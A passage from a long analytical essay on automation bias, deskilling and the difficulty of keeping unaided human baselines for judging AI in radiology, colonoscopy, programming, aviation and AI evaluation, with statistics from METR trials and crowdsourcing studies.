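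But opposing lawyers do not always get to see what the software discards. No general rule requires anyone to check a sample of the discarded documents, and the party that owns them usually reads the sample itself. The defendants in *Da Silva Moore* were unusually open. Even so, a bad search does not by itself send anyone to prison, and both sides normally have lawyers who can argue about the search before the trial.

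Lawyers can settle most disagreements about relevance by reading the document again. A Horizon shortfall concerned cash that should have been in a branch months earlier, and nobody could tell from the accounts whether it was missing. Medicine is in between. A hospital can have a radiologist reread a scan that its AI cleared, but it may not learn whether there was a tumour until the patient has a biopsy or falls ill.

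The Post Office's conduct also limits what the Horizon case shows about the presumption alone. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and it withheld evidence that the law already required it to disclose. With an honest prosecutor, the same presumption would have led to fewer wrongful convictions. A hospital that presumes its AI is right may have no comparable motive to hide the AI's mistakes, though it may not want to pay to find them.

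Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Its faults were errors in code, and engineers with the logs could often trace a false shortfall to a particular bug. When an AI misreads a scan, there may be a complete record of its input and output without anyone being able to explain the error. The records would then be more useful for counting mistakes than for explaining any one of them, so a radiologist who has to defend an override would need the AI's error rate on similar scans more than its logs.

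Two cases cannot show how often preferring a computer goes wrong, especially when one of them is famous because it was a disaster. It is also hard to judge how well technology-assisted review works in ordinary cases, because law firms have little reason to publish what they missed. The cases do suggest that whoever benefits from a presumption in favour of software should have to keep the records needed to challenge it, and hand them over when someone brings a challenge. For document review, a sample of the documents the software discarded supplies much of that evidence at a modest cost, if the lawyers who read the sample can still recognise a relevant document without the software's help.

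## Do people who work with AI remain able to check it?

When a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software also missed, the software may have contributed to her error in one of three ways. Seeing that the software had marked nothing may have led her to miss a tumour she would otherwise have found, which is automation bias. She may have lost the ability to find such tumours unaided after a period of relying on the software, which researchers call *deskilling*. Or she may have trained with the software from the start and never learned to find them.

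A hospital needs to know whether a radiologist deferred to the software (automation bias), lost the skill of reading scans alone, or never learned it, because the remedies differ. Hiding the software's output until she has recorded her own reading should prevent automation bias on that scan, but it won't help if she can't read a scan alone. Practice may restore a skill she has lost, but if she never had it, someone has to teach her.

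### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

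The experiment cannot show how often radiologists are misled in a hospital, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI and 30% of the later ones were wrong. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial product instead. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they lost nearly half their ability to catch the software's misses, apparently because a missing mark was enough to mislead them.

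The software's false alarms had a different effect. On 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the readers' median rate of correctly clearing the patient rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Perhaps the marks made readers examine the marked spots and reject them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. But readers may instead have become less willing to recall anyone when they had AI, which would reduce both the cancers they found and their false alarms.

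The effect in ordinary screening could be much smaller, because the software was wrong on nearly half of the test set and everyone read without AI first. But the effect is in the same direction as in the German screening figures, where radiologists with AI found fewer of the cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

Language models can mislead physicians too, even those trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered suggestions, while the other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted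 serious errors for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, its physicians chose the correct diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

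Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group working without advice, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment that compared the accuracy of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been without any.

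None of these participants could be sued for disagreeing with the AI, so fear of liability does not explain why they followed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. But a hospital's radiologists may all use the same software, so a flaw in it can mislead all of them, whereas a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few.

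### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that were taking part in a trial of detection software. The centres introduced the software in late 2021, and it then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors did not choose which patients to examine without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software's arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

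Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the software, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, compared with six). If the doctors did get worse, it may have been mostly at finding small growths, and the guideline panels disagree about how much those matter.

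A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The later patients were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but not for how rushed the doctors were, because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

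In the second period, doctors performing colonoscopies with the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. Exposure to the software may have made them less careful even when it was switched on. But the drop could also have causes other than deskilling, such as later patients having fewer adenomas or busier doctors inspecting less thoroughly.

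Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the decline, because the doctors had built up their skills over decades and still did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Such a lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Their result also raises a problem for randomised trials of the software. If doctors who alternate between working with and without AI become worse on the days without it, a trial compares the software with unaided work that has already deteriorated. In Poland, detection was 28.4% before the software arrived. Afterwards it was 22.4% without the software and 25.3% with it, so the software seems to raise detection if only the later figures are compared. Unaided work could then look deficient partly because the doctors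 in the trial had been using AI.

### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study in Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did about 5,000 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, each working first without software, then with it, and then without it again. The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, while the Polish study counted patients with an adenoma of any size, so the rates in the table are comparable only within each row.

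| Share of patients with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. This is encouraging, but the study was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve between the first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. Their flat result (after adjustment for differences between patients) could therefore mean that the software prevented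 some learning.

Both studies could also be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the researchers measured them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would be good news about doctors' underlying skill, but not about their ability to check the software, because a hospital needs them to catch the software's mistakes while they are using it.

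A third study followed 53 doctors from 2021 to 2023 at one Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had detection software. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that doctors with high starting detection rates kept improving in the rooms without software, while those with low starting rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it reassuring but points out that it covered only one centre, included no beginners, and involved researchers who had helped develop the software. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In the same study, doctors without the software found more large adenomas and cancers, so a steady adenoma rate may not mean that doctors using it were inspecting equally well.

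Some evidence suggests that software can help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study used past records of only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

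### Skills that people never learn

The doctors in the Polish study had decades of experience before the software arrived, but future doctors will not. In a *Guardian* article summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*专家警示医学生过度依赖AI*, 2026), Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to. They write that trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out, and learn from the embarrassment. A trainee can now ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

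Some of the best evidence comes from programming, because researchers can teach people something new and test them within an hour or so. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All of them wrote programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished the programming only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

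The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's code. The group without AI had probably practiced it more, because they ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them. But AI users who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better on the quiz than those who had it do the work. The AI users chose how to use the assistant, so some of those who did better may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure how much either group would remember a month later. Longer experiments are difficult, partly because some developers now decline to work without AI.

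A larger experiment in a Turkish high school had a similar result. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand students mathematics practice with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the following exam, which everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. These students did 127% better in practice than those without AI, but about the same in the exam. This design therefore removed the harm, but even a large improvement in practice did not mean that students had learned more.

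In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, and then alone again. They used the AI more when it was cheaper to consult, and those who asked for its help did worse once it was gone. This may be partly because people who were struggling asked for help more often. The researchers think the harm comes from help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

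Outside experiments, the effect seems to depend on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the practice records of 10,419 people on the competitive programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025, looking for a pattern that might indicate AI use. Most users with a stronger pattern improved more slowly, but those who went on to elite contests did not, and some did better in contests that forbade AI. The contests may have selected people who used AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practice. Programmers can produce equally good work with AI whether or not they have learned anything, so measuring their learning requires a test without AI.

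An employer who looks only at output can therefore miss the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use have the same weakness, because they capture the use of existing skills far better than the learning of new ones. It concludes that nobody is in a good position to tell whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### What pilots have learned

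Airlines have more experience of this problem than hospitals do. Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical flight, and pilots take over when something goes wrong. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but one pilot pulled its nose up until it stalled, and the crew did not recognise the stall in time to recover. All 228 people on board died.

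One accident cannot show that automation eroded the pilots' skills, but simulator studies give some idea of which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that practice also matters for control by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots.

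Trouble recognising failures is the more worrying result for anyone who has to check a machine. A pilot gets a warning when the autopilot disconnects, although she may have only seconds to respond. A radiologist has more time, but she gets no warning when software misses a tumour.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because it was concerned that constant use of automation did not maintain their skills. Since 2019 it has also required airline pilots to practise certain emergencies by hand in a simulator, including unreliable airspeed readings like those on flight 447. Bajaj and Sakran similarly want medical trainees to regularly handle cases without AI. This would be easier to arrange for reading scans, where trainees can practise on old cases with known outcomes, than for decisions about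 patients who need treatment now.

### Which skills can safely go?

Not every lost skill is worth saving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix the problem if something went wrong. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), he says that 15 to 20 years later, the technology has improved enough for surgeons to deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

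In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for colonoscopy. They argue that an endoscopist who no longer has to search every video frame for small growths can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the automation is unavailable, working poorly or misleading. In another letter about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov fear that endoscopists will wait for the software's marks instead of searching. The software cannot mark a growth that the camera never reaches, and current products do not warn the doctor when she has left part of the bowel unexamined.

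People can safely lose a skill only if nobody needs it to detect the machine's failures. Chehade's example nearly meets this condition, because a surgeon can usually see that a patient is bleeding even if she couldn't have done the operation the old way, though she still needs a way to stop the bleeding. Programmers can likewise stop checking long proofs by hand, as long as they can still judge whether the proof is about the right property.

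Reading mammograms does not meet the condition yet. When software overlooks a tumour, the people most likely to notice in time are those who can find tumours without its help. Some radiologists, though not all, need to keep that skill and read enough scans to catch the software's failures. If a screening programme let the skill fade, it would have to rely on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to reveal what the software had missed. It would then learn of the misses up to two years late, while the cancers kept growing.

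## Can AI be tested once unaided human results are scarce?

To test AI, researchers also need people who work without it. In a trial, these people handle the control group's cases, as when two radiologists read mammograms without AI software in MASAI. On a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, they supply the human score. In many tests, they supply the *labels*, the answers that count as correct, as 100 annotators did in Kohli's test of nine models.

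A control group or a human score shows how AI compares with people, while labels show whether its answers are right. In some fields, AI's answers can be checked without relying on human judgment, so those fields would lose much less if unaided work disappeared.

### Developers who would not give up AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has already had trouble keeping a control group. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. They recorded their screens, which let the researchers check that they followed the rules.

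Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Without the control group, all of them would probably have kept believing the tools saved time.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February but called them an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

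| | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the second trial suggests a modest time saving or none. But more programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

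Holding back a few tasks like that can hide nearly all of AI's benefit. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours with it. The whole list takes 56 hours unaided and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 64%. If the programmer submits only the eight tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving.

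Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI came out too low.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate how much AI helps, though it says the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority. I think METR is right about the direction of the error, but its reasoning depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial they were wrong about whether AI saved them time. They may be better at spotting the tasks where AI helps most than at estimating an average, since it is hard to mistake a 2-hour job for a 20-hour one.

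Lower pay is another possible explanation. METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, and a programmer who would give up AI for $150 might not do so for $50. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. It could have tested the effect of pay by offering the old rate to half of the programmers, chosen at random. Researchers can still get unaided results by paying more if money is the main obstacle, but they may soon be unable to get any if programmers will not give up AI at any reasonable price.

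When METR repeated its study, 57 developers took part, but they and the tasks they submitted were probably no longer typical. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) wrongly reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate.

### How METR measures AI now

METR has since tried several other methods. According to The Next Web, it published a survey in May in which developers said AI made them twice as valuable to their organisations. METR's own first trial is the best reason to doubt such estimates.

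METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids both kinds of refusal. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, because everyone had eight hours for the same one, speeding up a program that trains an AI model further. They also didn't have to give up AI, because they were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

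This design can track progress from one model to the next, but it cannot show what AI adds to unaided work. A hospital that compared only new software with old could learn that the new version was better, but not whether either was better than a radiologist alone. Multiplying the gains from a series of such trials would not reveal this either, because the series has to start with a comparison with unaided people, and a gain on one task may not carry over to another.

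METR's best-known measure still depends on human results. A model's *time horizon* is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first estimates the human time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

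Timing one expert on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and the expert may fail. In March, METR (2026) described a set of about 230 tasks, with human times observed for some and estimated for others. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long tasks more often had "guesstimated" times. She put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, which was so wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks.

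ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much the uncertainty in human times matters. METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for those who failed, who would presumably have needed longer, raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every human time would double the horizons of both old and new models, leaving the ratio between them the same.

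The trend would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. Those people would finish faster than a typical expert, so the newest models' horizons would look too short and progress would look slower than it is.

METR also needs people to judge work that has no checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

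Where nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare the present with the past. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR then had to judge how much of the change was due to AI, and tentatively put it at 80%. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

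Another substitute is to compare organisations that adopt AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, did this with 718 firms and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but that code review then became a bottleneck. Once every firm has adopted the tools, researchers can use this method to compare new tools with old ones, as METR's pilot did, but not to compare AI-assisted work with unaided work.

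### People who use AI when they should be working alone

People who agree to work unaided may use AI anyway. Researchers often recruit participants through online marketplaces such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where crowd workers do small tasks for pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 155 people, including 100 researchers who had run studies with crowd workers. Of those 100, 58% had used the workers to evaluate AI outputs and 38% to train AI models. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

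Copied answers do the most damage when they become the labels a model is tested against. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and workers always label correctly when they work alone. If they copy one label in ten from the model, it is marked correct on all of those and scores 82% overall. If they copy eight in ten, it scores 96%.

Both rates are realistic for some platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. The groups had only about 50 people each, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. But disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

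The best recent figure for Prolific is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with 712,930 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over those three years. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-written answers in studies after 2022 than before. Use may therefore have jumped when ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off.

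The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose histories the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

Contamination of 1% would hardly affect most human baselines. But 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small study that recruited a few of them could have a much higher rate. Workers who used AI also had little reason to stop. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision where the instructions had explicitly forbidden AI, and all 60 were paid. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not screen.

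So far, refusal to participate seems to me the bigger threat to research on skilled work. A researcher can watch people's screens, as METR did, but only if they agree to take part.

### Records that contain only the machine's answers

Hospitals' patient records already contain many labels, most of them doctors' diagnoses. Froomkin and colleagues asked in 2019 what would happen once machines made nearly all diagnoses. If a machine consistently misreads some set of symptoms and doctors act on its diagnosis, the records may contain nothing that points to a different one.

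A hospital might see 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, of whom 950 have disease A and 50 have disease B. Its AI diagnoses A every time, and the hospital records 1,000 cases of A. If the hospital later tests the AI against those records, the AI scores 100%. A better AI that diagnosed every patient correctly would score 95%, and the hospital would probably reject it.

The patients' response to treatment might still reveal the error, because those with B may not recover. Froomkin and colleagues think the problem becomes far more serious when machines also choose the treatment. If everyone with those symptoms gets the same drug, nobody sees how the 50 patients would have done on another one, and their poor results look like the drug's ordinary failure rate. Another difficulty is that when a new kind of scanner arrives, somebody has to label its first images, and by then fewer doctors may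 be able to do so.

This loop is a prediction about a future in which machines make nearly all diagnoses. In breast screening, a milder version already favours radiologists when comparisons with AI use their original readings, because those readings decided who had further tests. Once AI decides whom to recall, the same bias will favour the AI.

### Waiting for the outcome

A biopsy can provide an independent check on an AI's reading of a scan, because the pathologist examines the tissue itself rather than the scan. But doctors take biopsies only when a person or a program has found something suspicious. Biopsies are therefore a good test for false alarms but a poor one for missed tumours, since a patient whose tumour the software misses won't get a biopsy unless someone objects.

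Interval cancers reveal some of those misses, though slowly. In MASAI, doctors diagnosed 82 of them among about 53,000 women with AI-supported screening. If a software update raised that number by a quarter, to about 102, in the next group of the same size, the programme would not have the full count for two years. Even then, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. A larger programme would get a clearer answer, but it would still have to wait two years, and the developers might have changed the software again by then.

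Some interval cancers were also not yet visible at the screening, so somebody has to re-read the old scan to judge whether the software missed a visible tumour. Outcome data reduce the number of cases that people must read, but the programme still needs readers who can find a tumour the software overlooked. The data also omit any later diagnosis that never reaches the programme's records.

Auditors can look at *restatements*, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Some errors surface without anyone searching for them. A supplier whose bill was left out of the accounts will eventually ask for the money, and the company will learn how many customers never paid. Other errors, such as a well-hidden fraud, may come out only if someone investigates. An audit firm that judged its software by counting restatements would therefore treat the software as correct wherever a fraud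 had gone undiscovered.

Outcomes are still worth collecting because they can expose mistakes that people and AI share, which comparing the two cannot reveal. Checking AI against outcomes works best for common problems that soon become apparent, and badly for rare problems or cases where the AI's answer determines whether anyone looks again.

### Proof without a human score

Mathematics can avoid the wait. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which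 a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading the proof nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so there was no human proof to compare with Claude's, and the checkers did not need one. Mathematicians still had to agree that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far less work than reading the proof.

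This works because the claim is formal. Nobody can formally state what makes a shadow on a mammogram a cancer or a company's allowance for unpaid debts reasonable. With software, people can state some requirements formally and forget others, as happened with the payroll file. A proof also doesn't show how much the AI helped. To find out how much faster mathematicians work with Claude, someone would still have to persuade a few of them to work without it.

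### Which fields still need unaided people

Mathematicians do not need unaided results to decide which proofs to accept. If a checker accepts a proof, it does not matter whether the author used AI, so there is no reason to presume anything about authors who didn't. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, though a forecast about 2040 can't be checked until then. Programmers can time a program or test whether it crashes, but they need human judgment to decide whether the code is easy to maintain and does what its users want.

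Breast screening needs unaided readings mainly because a missed tumour may otherwise take up to two years to come to light. A radiologist who reads alone may find it the same day. Colonoscopy probably needs independent inspections even more, since a growth the doctor leaves behind may take many years to become cancer, if it ever does. Auditors need unaided judgments for estimates about the future and for frauds that would otherwise stay hidden.

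Unaided human judgments are needed most where human judgment is the standard. No biopsy or later event can settle whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit or whether a philosophical argument is good. If everyone who judges these things has seen the AI's answer first, testing the AI against their judgments partly measures how persuasive it is.

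## How can institutions keep unassisted human baselines, and at what cost?

The most direct way for a hospital to learn how well its doctors work without AI is to switch the software off for some patients. It should pick those patients at random, because doctors may not choose typical cases. In the German screening study, for example, some radiologists left the AI viewer when they reached the harder scans.

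For colonoscopy, the only practical way may be to do some procedures without the software. The doctor searches live video as the camera moves, so she would have to inspect the bowel twice to get one result without the software and another with it. Hospitals have easier options for scans, but those measure something slightly different from work in which the doctor knows that no software will follow.

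### How many unaided cases it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to notice a fall in unaided detection as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call this second figure the test's *power*. In each period, the hospital needs about this many unaided colonoscopies:

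*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The answer is 7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 in each period. Detecting a fall half as large, to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 in each period. The numbers actually needed are somewhat higher, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results.

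This kind of baseline describes a group of doctors rather than any one doctor. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after the software arrived. At that pace, one doctor would need six years to do 820, and her skill could change several times before she finished.

One drawback of keeping an unassisted baseline is that doctors miss more adenomas. In the pooled trials, software raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that examines 820 patients without it will find adenomas in about 66 fewer of them, though most of those adenomas would be small.

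### Is it wrong to withhold the software?

Froomkin and colleagues considered dividing the whole population in two, with machine-informed care for one half and ordinary care for a control group. They thought this was probably a non-starter once people believed the machine was better, because the control group would get substandard care. They also saw no way to decide how large the group should be or how long to keep it. But they recognised that without a control group, doctors who are supposed to spot a machine's errors may have nothing to compare the machine with.

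The ethical objection is strongest where good trials favour the software, as they do in Swedish breast screening. In colonoscopy, guideline panels disagree about whether the software helps patients, so care with or without it is defensible, and a hospital that switches it off on some days can tell patients so.

The design also doesn't need to divide the population in half. The four Polish centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived. If they had switched it off on one day in five, chosen at random, they would have done 820 unaided colonoscopies in about nine months. They would need to choose which days after booking the patients, or doctors could save difficult cases for days with software. The design also fails if doctors refuse to take part, as many of METR's programmers did.

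### Reading first and looking at the AI afterwards

A hospital can get unaided judgments on scans without denying anyone the software. In *human-first reading*, a radiologist records her finding, and the system locks it before showing her the AI's result. Any change she then makes goes into a separate entry. The patient benefits from both readings, which removes most of the ethical objection, and the hospital gets an unaided judgment on every scan instead of just a sample.

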